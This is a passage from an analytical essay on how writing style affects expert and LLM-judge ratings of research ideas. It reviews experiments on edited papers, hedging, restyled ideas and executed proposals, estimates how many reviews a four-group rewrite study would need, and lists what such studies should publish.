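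The tidy five-step structure that identified plans as model-written may have come partly from the template, which allowed at most five steps. The models perhaps treated this maximum as a target. Such a limit can create a difference between the arms that wouldn't appear in free-form plans.

In *IdeaTaste*, half the proposals shared at least a research problem with one of the 2026 papers, and half had no counterpart. Reviewers flagged 86% of each group. If they had relied mainly on an unusual choice of problem, they should have flagged fewer of the proposals that shared a problem with a human paper. They probably relied more on the writing, the details of the plan or the lack of results, but the study can't separate these.

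Asking raters for their reasons helps, but people don't always know what tipped them off, and the physics reviewers sometimes interpreted the same feature in opposite ways. A more informative test would show different raters different versions of the same ideas: the original, the rewrite, and the bare list of statements from the content audit. If raters identified the source of 85% of the originals, 67% of the rewrites and 65% of the lists, the rewriting would have removed most of the stylistic cues, and raters would owe nearly all their remaining accuracy to the content. If they identified only 50% of the lists, their 67% accuracy on the rewrites would suggest that the writing still contains cues that a better prompt might remove.

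It is safer to ask raters who they think wrote a text after they have scored it, because asking first can change the scores, which are what the study is trying to measure. But the score can then influence the guess, since a rater who dislikes an idea may decide that a model wrote it. So if texts that raters attributed to a model have lower scores, this doesn't show that raters scored them lower because they thought a model wrote them.

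## Experiments that change the writing and keep the research the same

An experiment that measures how much writing affects scores has to collect scores for at least two versions of a text describing the same research. None of the experiments below asked experts to rate the same research ideas with and without style normalisation, which would be the most direct test. The experiments with expert readers used papers, abstracts and grant applications, while the one that restyled research ideas used LLM judges. Any estimate of how much of the effect of writing style a rewrite can remove from experts' scores of ideas therefore has to be inferred from these related experiments.

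Correlations between writing and success are hard to interpret. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng et al., 2024) found that grant proposals with more promotional language were up to twice as likely to be funded, and that such language reflected how innovative a proposal was. The funders may have responded to the wording, the ideas, or both.

### Economics papers before and after editing

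*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) is the strongest of these experiments with expert readers. It used 30 papers by 22 doctoral students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One reorganised the text and the other polished the sentences. Thirty economists each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists didn't know about the editing, and at the end only six guessed that the study was about writing.

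A separate group of 18 writing professionals confirmed that the editing had worked, scoring the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations higher for writing quality, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists also judged the edited versions more favorably, but by a smaller margin.

| What the economists judged | Average for originals | Change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of the paper | | +0.20 standard deviations (about 0.4 points out of 10) |
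| Chance of accepting it for a conference | 58.8% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 33.1% | +4.1 percentage points |
| Chance of rejecting it without review | 47.7% | −5.1 percentage points (not significant) |
| Quality of the writing | | +0.20 standard deviations (just short of significance) |

The estimate for overall quality is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 0.4 standard deviations. The percentages are predictions the economists gave on a slider, not real acceptances, but they are still large enough to matter. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a study of one economics journal in which a paper's chance of getting past the editor's desk rose by 3.7 percentage points if an author had once worked with the editor.

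The economists' scores for the writing rose no more than their scores for the papers as a whole, and only a third as much as the writing professionals' scores. Economists may notice only some of the improvement in the prose and credit the rest to the research, though the estimates are too rough to establish this. If so, telling raters to ignore the writing won't help much, because they can't discount improvements they haven't noticed.

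Feld and colleagues argue that the editing didn't change the technical content. The editors weren't economists and were told not to change it, and the students checked the edited papers for changes in meaning. But by the test used earlier to separate style from content, the editing probably went beyond style. Under the guideline, the editors had to remove hedging except where a statement needed qualification, and make sure each abstract gave the research question, how the paper answered it and the main findings. If a student had left the main finding out of the abstract, the editors would have moved it there from the body of the paper. The economists typically spent four and a half minutes on a paper, so some may never have reached that finding in the original version.

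Because the reading time was short, this experiment's results also apply better to quick screening than to careful review. Reviewers in the 2024 study of research ideas spent about 32 minutes on a much shorter text, so they may have relied less on the prose.

In that study, the standard deviation of novelty scores across individual reviews was about 1.8 points, so an effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be about 0.36 points, a little under half of the 0.80-point gap between human and model ideas. This rough estimate assumes that the writing in the two arms differed as much as the original and edited economics papers did.

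In the economics experiment, improving writing quality by one standard deviation raised perceived quality by a third of a standard deviation (0.20 / 0.60). At that rate, writing would explain the whole gap only if the two arms differed by about 1.3 standard deviations in writing quality. A hurried note and a polished model draft might differ that much, but Si and colleagues had already rewritten both arms into one style. The conversion also assumes that writing affects novelty ratings as much as ratings of overall quality, and the economists did not rate novelty or feasibility.

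Style normalisation would presumably help the worst-written texts most, but this experiment doesn't establish that. The writing professionals saw a much larger improvement in the papers they had initially scored low. But the economists' quality scores rose by 0.29 standard deviations for those papers and 0.12 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

An older experiment, published by J. Scott Armstrong in 1980, suggests the opposite. According to Feld and colleagues, he altered the wording of the conclusions of four management papers, and his results suggest that experts judged papers less favourably when the writing was better. Feld and colleagues trust their own result more because they used 30 whole papers and professional editors. Still, some readers may take difficult prose as a sign of competence, in which case a rewriter that simplifies everything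 would lower the scores of whichever arm had the denser texts.

### Abstracts in non-standard English

*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) tested the opposite change by making good prose worse. The researchers started with four real abstracts on language and communication. One native Chinese speaker translated them into Chinese and another translated them back into English. The researchers then corrected any errors in the description of the research but kept the English unidiomatic. For example, "development of tone in bilingual children" in the standard version is "development of the tone in bilingual child" in the other.

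Scholars rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale. They rated the abstracts in non-standard English lower, and the difference just reached significance in the main analysis (p = 0.048).

Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results statistically inconclusive, which seems right. Of the 96 people who received a working version of the survey, only 37 rated all four abstracts and another 16 rated some. Because of a mistake in the setup, only two of the four abstracts appeared in both versions. In a comparison of just those two, the difference in ratings was no longer significant (p = 0.21). One of them was clearly rated higher in standard English, and the other showed no such trend.

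The translation may also have changed the meaning slightly. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues note that a reader could take "the tone" to mean one particular tone, and they didn't test whether people understood both versions equally well. They analysed only the ratings of scientific quality, so this experiment doesn't show whether the writing affects ratings of novelty or feasibility.

Whether experts mark down unidiomatic English matters for style normalisation because grammatical errors are among the first things a rewrite removes, and in a comparison with language models nearly all of them will be in the human-written texts. If experts do mark it down, correcting it should raise the human scores.

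### Grant applications without the proposal

Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, studied a much more drastic change. The Dutch Research Council was assessing 182 applications from early-career researchers for awards of €800,000. It recruited 41 extra panellists whose scores would not affect the outcome. Half, chosen at random, received each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the rest received the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research.

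Simsek and colleagues measured how often an extra panellist ranked a pair of applications in the same order as someone on the regular panel, whose members all had the full text. Random scoring would give 50% agreement. The extra panellists agreed with the regular panel on 58.9% of pairs when they had the full proposals and on 55.2% when they had only the summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Agreement was even lower on the separate score for the proposed research, at 53.4% with the full text and 50.1% without it.

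This doesn't show that writing has no effect on scores. Withholding a proposal removes research content as well as prose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Simsek and colleagues also measured whether panellists agreed, not whether the text influenced them. If a fluent proposal impressed one panellist and irritated another, it would change both scores without bringing them closer together. If reading the full text raised every applicant's score equally, the rankings wouldn't change. The panellists could also still use the CV, whereas someone rating anonymous ideas has only the text.

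The result is mildly reassuring for studies that reduce ideas to short summaries, because the summaries did not detectably change the rankings. But the panellists agreed so little about the full proposals that the summaries could not have reduced their agreement much. The experiment also has no separate results for novelty or feasibility, because the panellists gave one score for the quality, innovative character and academic impact of the research, and did not score feasibility separately.

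### Research ideas in 15 versions

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* comes closest to the missing experiment, because it compares scores for the same research ideas written in different styles. However, the scores come from LLM judges, which may have different biases from experts, so an effect of style on their scores doesn't establish that style affects experts' scores.

The researchers took 600 ideas from papers at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, and used the model DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 versions of each. Some versions were meant to change only the presentation, by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or practical value. Others changed the research itself, by removing its substance or by adding a logical flaw or useful information. Six language models scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

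The researchers summarise the effect of presentation in a Style Bias Index. It compares each restyled version with a plain version, and subtracts the change that a simple paraphrase causes:

*index = average size of [(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)]*

"Size" here means absolute value. The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average distance between the styled score and the paraphrase score. Suppose a judge raises one idea from 6 to 7 when the language becomes grander and lowers another from 7 to 6. The average score hasn't changed, but the index is 1. The index therefore measures how unstable the scores are and can't show whether a style helps or hurts. Some of that instability might appear even if a judge scored the same text twice.

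For the four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.566. Clarity moved most (1.185), which is reasonable because clarity is partly about presentation. Feasibility came next (0.702). If these figures cover the same judgments, novelty, significance and rigour moved by only about 0.31 on average. This is the only experiment here that measures novelty and feasibility separately, and it is a little surprising that feasibility moved more, since the debate over human and model ideas has centred on novelty. Perhaps a detailed or confident description makes the work sound already planned.

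Some of the rewrites meant to change only the presentation also changed the research. When people compared a sample of them with the source ideas, they judged that about 93% had kept the scientific substance. (The main text gives 93.1% of 320 pairs, while the table gives 92.5% of 240.) The share was lowest, at 87.5%, for rewrites that combined grand vision, novelty claims and practical value. A judge could therefore have been right to score one in eight of those rewrites differently from the source idea.

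The restyling also changed which ideas ranked highest. About 4.6% of the ideas in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30 differed between styles.

When one version had more substance or fewer flaws than another, the general-purpose judges scored it higher only 50.4% of the time. This is a poor result, though it isn't the same as guessing, because ties count as failures.

Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring didn't help, since the index stayed about the same (0.581). Giving the general-purpose judges titles and abstracts of papers related to the idea lowered their average index from 0.73 to 0.32. But their success rate at rewarding better research also fell, from 54% to 44%.

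OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of only 0.078 when it was given a fixed set of papers from the idea's field, but it never scored the better version higher. It had apparently started giving almost everything the same score. Style normalisation carries the same risk if it makes all the ideas look alike.

### Confident and cautious papers

In *Style over Substance?*, six language models reviewed the 504 rewritten conference papers described earlier. Besides the confident and cautious versions, there was one with vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native writers and one with those typical of non-native writers, both without grammatical errors. The models saw one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

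| Reviewer | Papers where the confident version scored higher | Papers where the cautious version scored higher | Average ratings, confident and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 and 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 and 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 and 5.3 |

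All six rated the confident versions higher on average, mostly by less than half a point. Differences this small can still affect decisions when many papers are near the threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

None of the six models had a significant preference between native and non-native phrasing. But when the researchers told three of them to give substantial weight to style, all three strongly preferred the native phrasing, so the versions were different enough to tell apart.

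Cautious wording seems to have lowered the models' scores more than confident wording raised them. All six models rated the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested, but adding emphatic words to the cautious versions didn't reliably raise scores. An LLM judge in *ResearchStudio-Idea* likewise ranked ideas lower when their descriptions openly listed undecided points.

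Part of this effect may be a correct response to weaker claims rather than a bias. The rewriting rules required the scope and evidence of each claim to stay the same, but a reader who sees nine times as many hedges could reasonably infer that the researchers were less confident in their results. Few real papers are likely to differ this much in hedging alone, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary comparison.

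This makes hedges more important than fluency in a study with LLM judges. If the rewriter removes more hedges from the human texts than from the model texts, it could raise the human scores without improving the ideas. Making non-native phrasing sound more native would probably have little effect on the scores.

In the models' written reviews, comments on presentation improved most for the confident versions, but changes in those comments were almost unrelated to changes in the overall ratings (r = 0.04). The models also commented more favourably on the papers' methodology, theory and contribution, so the confident wording seems to have affected their view of the research itself.

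### Shorter answers in creativity tests

Two other experiments used a standard creativity test, in which the task is to list unusual uses for an everyday object. The answers are much simpler than research ideas, but language models tend to add detail to both.

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban used four automatic scoring tools to compare answers from seven language models with those of 30 people. The model answers scored much higher for originality, with a median Cohen's d of 1.46. Urban and colleagues then reworded the model answers to be less wordy while keeping the core ideas. The advantage fell by about 45%, to 0.80.

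Urban and colleagues reworded only the model answers, so only those answers could lose content. It is also hard to separate wordiness from the idea itself. In an earlier study, a model suggested turning a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden" with fine sand, a few pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks. Cutting this answer to "Portable Zen Garden" removes the explanation of how it would work and some of the wit, and a rater might fairly find the shorter answer less original.

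Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, quote that example and used the same kind of trimming, but on the human answers as well. In their study, 81 psychology students and 81 separate ChatGPT-4o conversations produced 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork. Two trained students had already rated the full answers without knowing where they came from. Three automatic raters scored the answers both in full and trimmed to their core ideas: OCSAI and CLAUS, which are models trained on earlier human ratings, and ChatGPT-4o itself.

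The table shows average originality from 1 to 5. Domanti and colleagues divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half.

| Rater | Full answers: ChatGPT | Full answers: more / less creative students | Core ideas: ChatGPT | Core ideas: more / less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.99 | 2.11 / 1.96 | Not rated | Not rated |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 / 2.62 | 2.77 | 2.80 / 2.46 |
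| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 / 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.10 / 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 / 2.37 | 2.06 | 2.78 / 2.04 |

All three automatic raters ranked ChatGPT's full answers first, but none ranked its core ideas above those of the more creative students. The change was largest when ChatGPT was the rater. Trimming the answers to their core ideas lowered its ratings of its own answers by 1.43 points and its ratings of the students' answers by only about 0.3.

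The comparison with the more creative students is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT. Domanti and colleagues divided the students separately for each rater, using that rater's own scores, so the "more creative" half includes students whom the rater happened to score generously. Averaging the two halves gives a rough comparison with all the students. On core ideas, ChatGPT is then still ahead in OCSAI's ratings (2.77 against 2.63), level in CLAUS's, and behind in its own (2.06 against 2.41). So trimming reduced ChatGPT's advantage with all three automatic raters, but put it behind the students overall only in its own ratings.

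### How far the results carry over to experts

The two human raters in Domanti and colleagues' study placed ChatGPT's full answers between those of the two groups of students. The extra detail may have impressed them less than it impressed the automatic raters, but they never rated the trimmed answers, so we can't tell whether trimming would have changed their scores too. They also gave 94% of the answers a 2, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Domanti and colleagues leave the effect of detail on human raters to future research.

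Their data show that an automatic rater can agree with people about one arm and still be a poor substitute for them when comparing two arms. OCSAI's scores correlated fairly well with the human ratings for the students' answers (r = 0.59) but only weakly when ChatGPT's answers were included (r = 0.28). Good agreement on ordinary papers doesn't make a rater a reliable substitute either. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human reviewers' scores for the original papers at least as well as the reviewers matched one another (0.882 against 0.835), yet it had the most lopsided preference for confident versions.

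Experts could be more or less sensitive to style than LLM judges, depending on the feature. In the physics and cosmology study, only the LLM judges favoured the model-written plans, which is consistent with polish influencing them more. Experts may be more sensitive to errors in English. The scholars in Politzer-Ahles and colleagues' experiment may have marked down non-standard English, while the six LLM reviewers scored non-native phrasing no differently. The rewrites the LLMs reviewed contained no grammatical errors, though, so the two experiments didn't test the same thing.

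## Measuring the effect of the rewrite and interpreting the ratings

To measure how rewriting affects experts' scores, a research team would need human and model proposals, each in its original and rewritten form. Experts would score all four groups, but no expert would see both versions of the same proposal, because someone who recognises an idea will tend to repeat their earlier score.

Researchers already build such collections to test detectors of AI-written text. *ARB* (2026) contains human texts, model texts on the same topics, and a model's rewrite of each text. It tests whether detectors still work after rewriting, so it has no quality ratings, but the same four groups would suit a study of research ideas.

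### What the four groups measure

The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

*effect of the rewrite = gap between the arms before the rewrite − gap after it*

Each gap is the average score of the model proposals minus that of the human proposals. The novelty scores in this example are invented.

| | Human proposals | Model proposals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
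| Rewrites | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Change | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The effect is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points, so the rewrite removed a little under half of the models' lead, partly by raising the human scores and partly by lowering the model scores. A study should report all four averages, because the effect can be zero even when the writing clearly matters. For example, if the rewrite raised the scores in both arms by a full point, the gap would stay the same.

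Each rater should probably see only originals or only rewrites, with equal numbers of human and model texts. A rough draft may look worse than usual beside a polished rewrite, and raters in a normal study never see that contrast. Because each rater scores equal numbers of human and model texts, a harsh rater lowers both averages equally and doesn't affect the gap between them.

### How many reviews the comparison needs

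In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the standard deviation of single novelty scores was about 1.775 points, averaged over the human and model ideas. If all reviews are independent and each of the four groups has *n* reviews, the smallest change in the gap that a study can reliably detect is

*2.8 × √(4 × 1.775² / n)*

The 4 is there because the calculation combines four averages, each with its own random error. The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, as in the earlier calculation for source guesses.

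With 114 reviews in each of the four groups, about as many as in each arm of the 2024 study, the smallest detectable change is about 0.93 points. That is larger than the 2024 study's novelty gap of 0.80, so a study of this size would have a fair chance of missing the effect even if the rewrite removed the entire gap.

Detecting a change of 0.40, half the gap, would take about 617 reviews per group, or 2,468 in all. At 32 minutes and $25 per review, as in the 2024 study, the reviews would require roughly 1,300 hours of experts' time and cost roughly $62,000. A target of 0.40 is sensible because the experiment with edited economics papers suggested a writing effect of around 0.36 points on this scale.

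A study needs fewer reviews if different raters score the original and the rewrite of every idea. A strong idea then raises both averages, so its quality cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The 2024 paper estimates that, of a total variance of about 3.15 in novelty scores, differences between ideas account for 0.41 and differences in reviewers' strictness for 0.80. The table shows how many reviews each group needs when a study removes one or both of these sources of variation.

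| Change in the gap | All reviews independent | Every idea rated in both versions | Every idea in both versions, and each rater scores both arms equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 154 | 134 | 95 |
| 0.40 | 617 | 537 | 380 |
| 0.20 | 2,470 | 2,147 | 1,518 |

Having experts rate both versions of each idea reduces the number of reviews needed by only about 13%, because experts' scores for the same idea vary far more than average scores vary between ideas. Balancing the mix of texts each rater receives saves more reviews, but even 380 per group means 1,520 across the four groups, about five times as many as Si and colleagues collected.

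These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they hold only if the rewrite changes every score in an arm by the same amount. Suppose its effect varies from idea to idea with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each arm has 49 ideas. Then the smallest change that 380 reviews per group can detect is about 0.49 points, not 0.40. More reviews of the same ideas won't remove this extra uncertainty, so the study would need more ideas.

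### Why a smaller gap is hard to interpret

If the gap fell by half a point, as in the invented example, the rewrite may have removed polish that had led raters to score the model ideas too highly. It may instead have deleted the details that made those ideas novel, or filled holes in the human ideas. The four averages would be the same in each case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

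The content audit helps separate these cases because it shows which proposals the rewriter altered. Suppose each arm has 50 proposals and the auditors find changed content in 10 per arm, with details mostly lost from the model proposals and mostly added to the human ones.

| Average change in score | 10 proposals with changed content | 40 proposals with intact content | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
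| Model proposals | −1.3 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| Human proposals | +0.8 | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Among the intact proposals, the gap fell by only 0.10 points, so most of the 0.50-point drop came from changes to the research. If ratings of the intact proposals had also changed by −0.3 and +0.2, a change in presentation would be the better explanation.

This comparison isn't conclusive. The texts that a rewriter damages are often the ones it had to change most, so their style also changed more than average. It is safer to repair the errors before anyone rates the texts and treat the repaired versions as the rewrites. The auditors should finish before they know any scores. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, for example, the people who settled disputes about whether a restyled idea had kept its content had no access to the judges' scores.

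A gap can also shrink because raters give nearly all the rewritten texts the same score, in which case the spread of scores within each arm will shrink too. A team can check for this directly by adding a few proposals with a known flaw, such as a test set that includes training examples. If raters notice the flaw in the original but miss it in the rewrite, the rewriting has removed or obscured information they need.

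Even a clean result would not show whether the rating gap before or after the rewrite is closer to the truth, because the rewritten style may have its own bias. It might, for instance, make cautious ideas look dull. Settling this requires evidence that doesn't come from reading proposals, most obviously from carrying out the ideas.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, by the same three researchers as the 2024 study, recruited 66 people to carry out ideas from that study, and 43 finished. Nineteen of them worked from human ideas and 24 from model ideas.

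Participants chose the topics they preferred, and the researchers randomly assigned them an idea from those topics so that they couldn't pick the ideas they liked best. Participants had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the researchers checked every change. The researchers stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method.

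Each participant wrote a paper of at least four pages in the standard format of a major language-processing conference and submitted it with the code. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project had four or five reviewers, who spent an average of 52.5 minutes on a review.

The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after execution.

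| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Model ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model ideas fell significantly further on all four scores. They had started ahead on every one and finished behind on every one. But the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the model ideas lost their lead, and only hints that the human ideas were better. (When each review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not on novelty.)

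Some of the fall is probably due to luck in the first round of scores. The model ideas that people completed had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 automatically ranked model ideas in the 2024 study. The completed human ideas had averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 for all human ideas. When new people do the rating, scores that were high partly by luck tend to fall, and those that were low partly by luck tend to rise.

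A more cautious comparison starts from the gaps between the full arms of 49. Measured this way, the model ideas lost about 0.9 points relative to the human ideas on novelty (the study reports 1.0), 1.2 on excitement (1.8), 1.0 on effectiveness (1.8) and 0.7 overall (1.3). Luck could therefore account for a good part of the reported difference, including nearly half of it on the overall score, but probably not for most of it on any score.

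### How the executed papers differed from the proposals

The researchers don't describe rewriting the finished papers into a common style. They did randomly assign the human and model ideas to writers from the same pool, which served a similar purpose because any difference in writing skill between the two groups should be due to chance. Reviewers scored the two groups the same on code quality (3.58 out of 5) and nearly the same on faithfulness to the original idea (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10).

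With only 43 participants, chance differences can still matter. Participants who carried out human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 for the other participants, but reported knowing their topics less well. Some cues also survived, since several papers kept the model's invented name for the method, such as "Adaptive Contextual Pruning".

Replacing the writer has an advantage over rewriting the text, because the new writer has to understand the method well enough to run it. But it is extremely expensive, and it can't show how much presentation mattered in the first round, since the reviewers, review form, prose and evidence all changed between rounds.

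### Why the model ideas lost more

Style normalisation kept the invented names and most of the extra length in the first-round proposals. If these features impressed reviewers, any advantage they gave should shrink when a person describes the same idea in a research paper.

The novelty scores fit this explanation best. Running an experiment doesn't change the proposed idea, yet novelty scores fell by a point for the model ideas and barely fell for the human ideas. Reviewers had to count papers published up to July 2024 as existing work in the first round and up to December 2024 in the second, but both arms had the same cutoffs.

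Disappointing results could also have lowered the novelty scores, because a reviewer who has just read that a method doesn't work may find it less original. Ideas whose excitement scores fell more usually lost more on novelty too (r = 0.74), and the link with effectiveness was weaker (r = 0.43). The fall in novelty is therefore consistent with a presentation effect, but it can't be used to measure one.

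Some model-generated ideas depended on things that sounded reasonable but didn't work when somebody tried them. One proposed to use ethical dilemmas from a dataset that doesn't exist. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the social and linguistic information its experiment needed. A third included a comparison that can't be run on models available only through a company's interface. After "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was executed, one reviewer wrote that its method hardly improved on prompting the model to show empathy.

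Participants' changes to the plans only partly support this explanation. Model ideas needed more changes of dataset (18 across 24 projects, compared with 11 across 19 for human ideas) and of evaluation metric (13 compared with 5). But participants had to fill in prompt details more often for human ideas (13 times compared with 7). On average, the two kinds of idea needed about the same number of changes, 3.1 per model idea and 2.9 per human idea.

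Some ideas also lost appealing features when participants carried them out. Six of the model ideas, and none of the human ones, proposed having people judge the results, but participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A first-round reviewer had praised one project's planned study with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a second-round reviewer criticised the same project for having no manual evaluation. These substitutions don't explain the overall result, because the model ideas' average scores fall slightly more when the six ideas are excluded.

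Scores given before execution barely predicted scores given afterwards. The correlations for overall score were −0.09 for model ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness, where the first score was explicitly a prediction, they were 0.17 and 0.02. Model ideas that reviewers rated more exciting before execution tended to score somewhat lower on excitement afterwards (−0.32).

Reviewers were often aware that experimental results were hard to predict from an idea. One wrote that a model-generated idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Very few reviewers in the first round commented on missing comparisons or weak experiments, but many did once they could see the results.

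But poor predictions alone should produce errors in both directions and in both arms, whereas the human ideas scored, on average, about as well for effectiveness after execution as reviewers had predicted. Reviewers must have been too generous to the model ideas in particular. One possible reason is that human ideas more often built on familiar techniques, so reviewers had a rough sense of how well they would work. When a method was unfamiliar, reviewers may have assumed it would work.

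Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, provide some evidence that the problem remains when the prose is similar. They took early versions of 26 research ideas and had a language model write two texts about each in a fixed format. One described the version the original researchers later carried out, based on their paper's abstract with the results removed. The other described the model's own untested attempt to improve the early idea.

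An LLM judge compared the researchers' versions with the untested versions without knowing which was which. It clearly preferred the researchers' version for novelty (19 pairs to 3). Its other choices were more closely divided, favoring the researchers' version for overall quality (13 to 10) and the untested version for effectiveness (13 to 10). The remaining pairs had no stable winner. The untested versions were longer (641 words compared with 504), so the presentation wasn't identical. An idea that has been carried out also isn't necessarily better than an untested one, and experts might have chosen differently.

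When Li and Chen gave the judge access to earlier papers, the researchers' lead on novelty shrank to 13 pairs against 9. The search found work similar to the researchers' specific claims, while the claims in some of the untested ideas were too general to match any. Vagueness may protect an idea from criticism until someone tries it, and style normalisation is not meant to remove vagueness.

The execution study doesn't settle how much each explanation contributed. Unworkable content and reviewers' optimism about unfamiliar methods seem to explain the effectiveness scores most directly, while presentation may have contributed more to the novelty scores. If rewriting removes bias and keeps the content, scores for the rewritten proposals should predict the results of execution better than scores for the originals. New experts could rate the 43 completed ideas in both forms to test this, if the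 original texts still exist. But with 43 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, so the test could detect only a large improvement.

### What a study should publish

Most readers will never run a four-group experiment, but they can judge a rewrite much better if the study publishes the following:

- The original texts. The team should ask the authors for permission when it recruits them, and remove anything that identifies them.
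- The rewritten texts, each matched to its original, so that other researchers can repeat the content audit.
- The full rewriting prompt, including any style example, and the instructions to anyone who edited texts by hand.
- The exact version of the model that did the rewriting, with its settings and the dates of use.
- The length of the texts in each arm, both before and after the rewrite. An average is not enough, because a few very long texts can raise it.
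- The errors that the content audit found in each arm, and what the auditors knew. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) is a useful example. Two people compared 80 rewrites with the 40 original abstracts, without knowing which of two models had written each one. The paper discloses that one was its first author and that the other had no further role in the study.
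- The source guesses for each arm, including "cannot tell", and the average scores of the texts that raters attributed to each source. Zhong and colleagues also asked reviewers how confident they were in their reviews, which would allow a check on whether hesitant reviewers relied more on their guess about the source.
- Scores for a subset of proposals that nobody rewrote, from both arms.

A small subset of unrewritten texts can't show that the rewrite was harmless. If a study the size of the 2024 one added 30 reviews of original texts in each arm, it could reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change was about 1.4 points or more. But if a dozen studies with similar rewrites each published such a subset, their combined results could detect changes as small as about 0.4 points.
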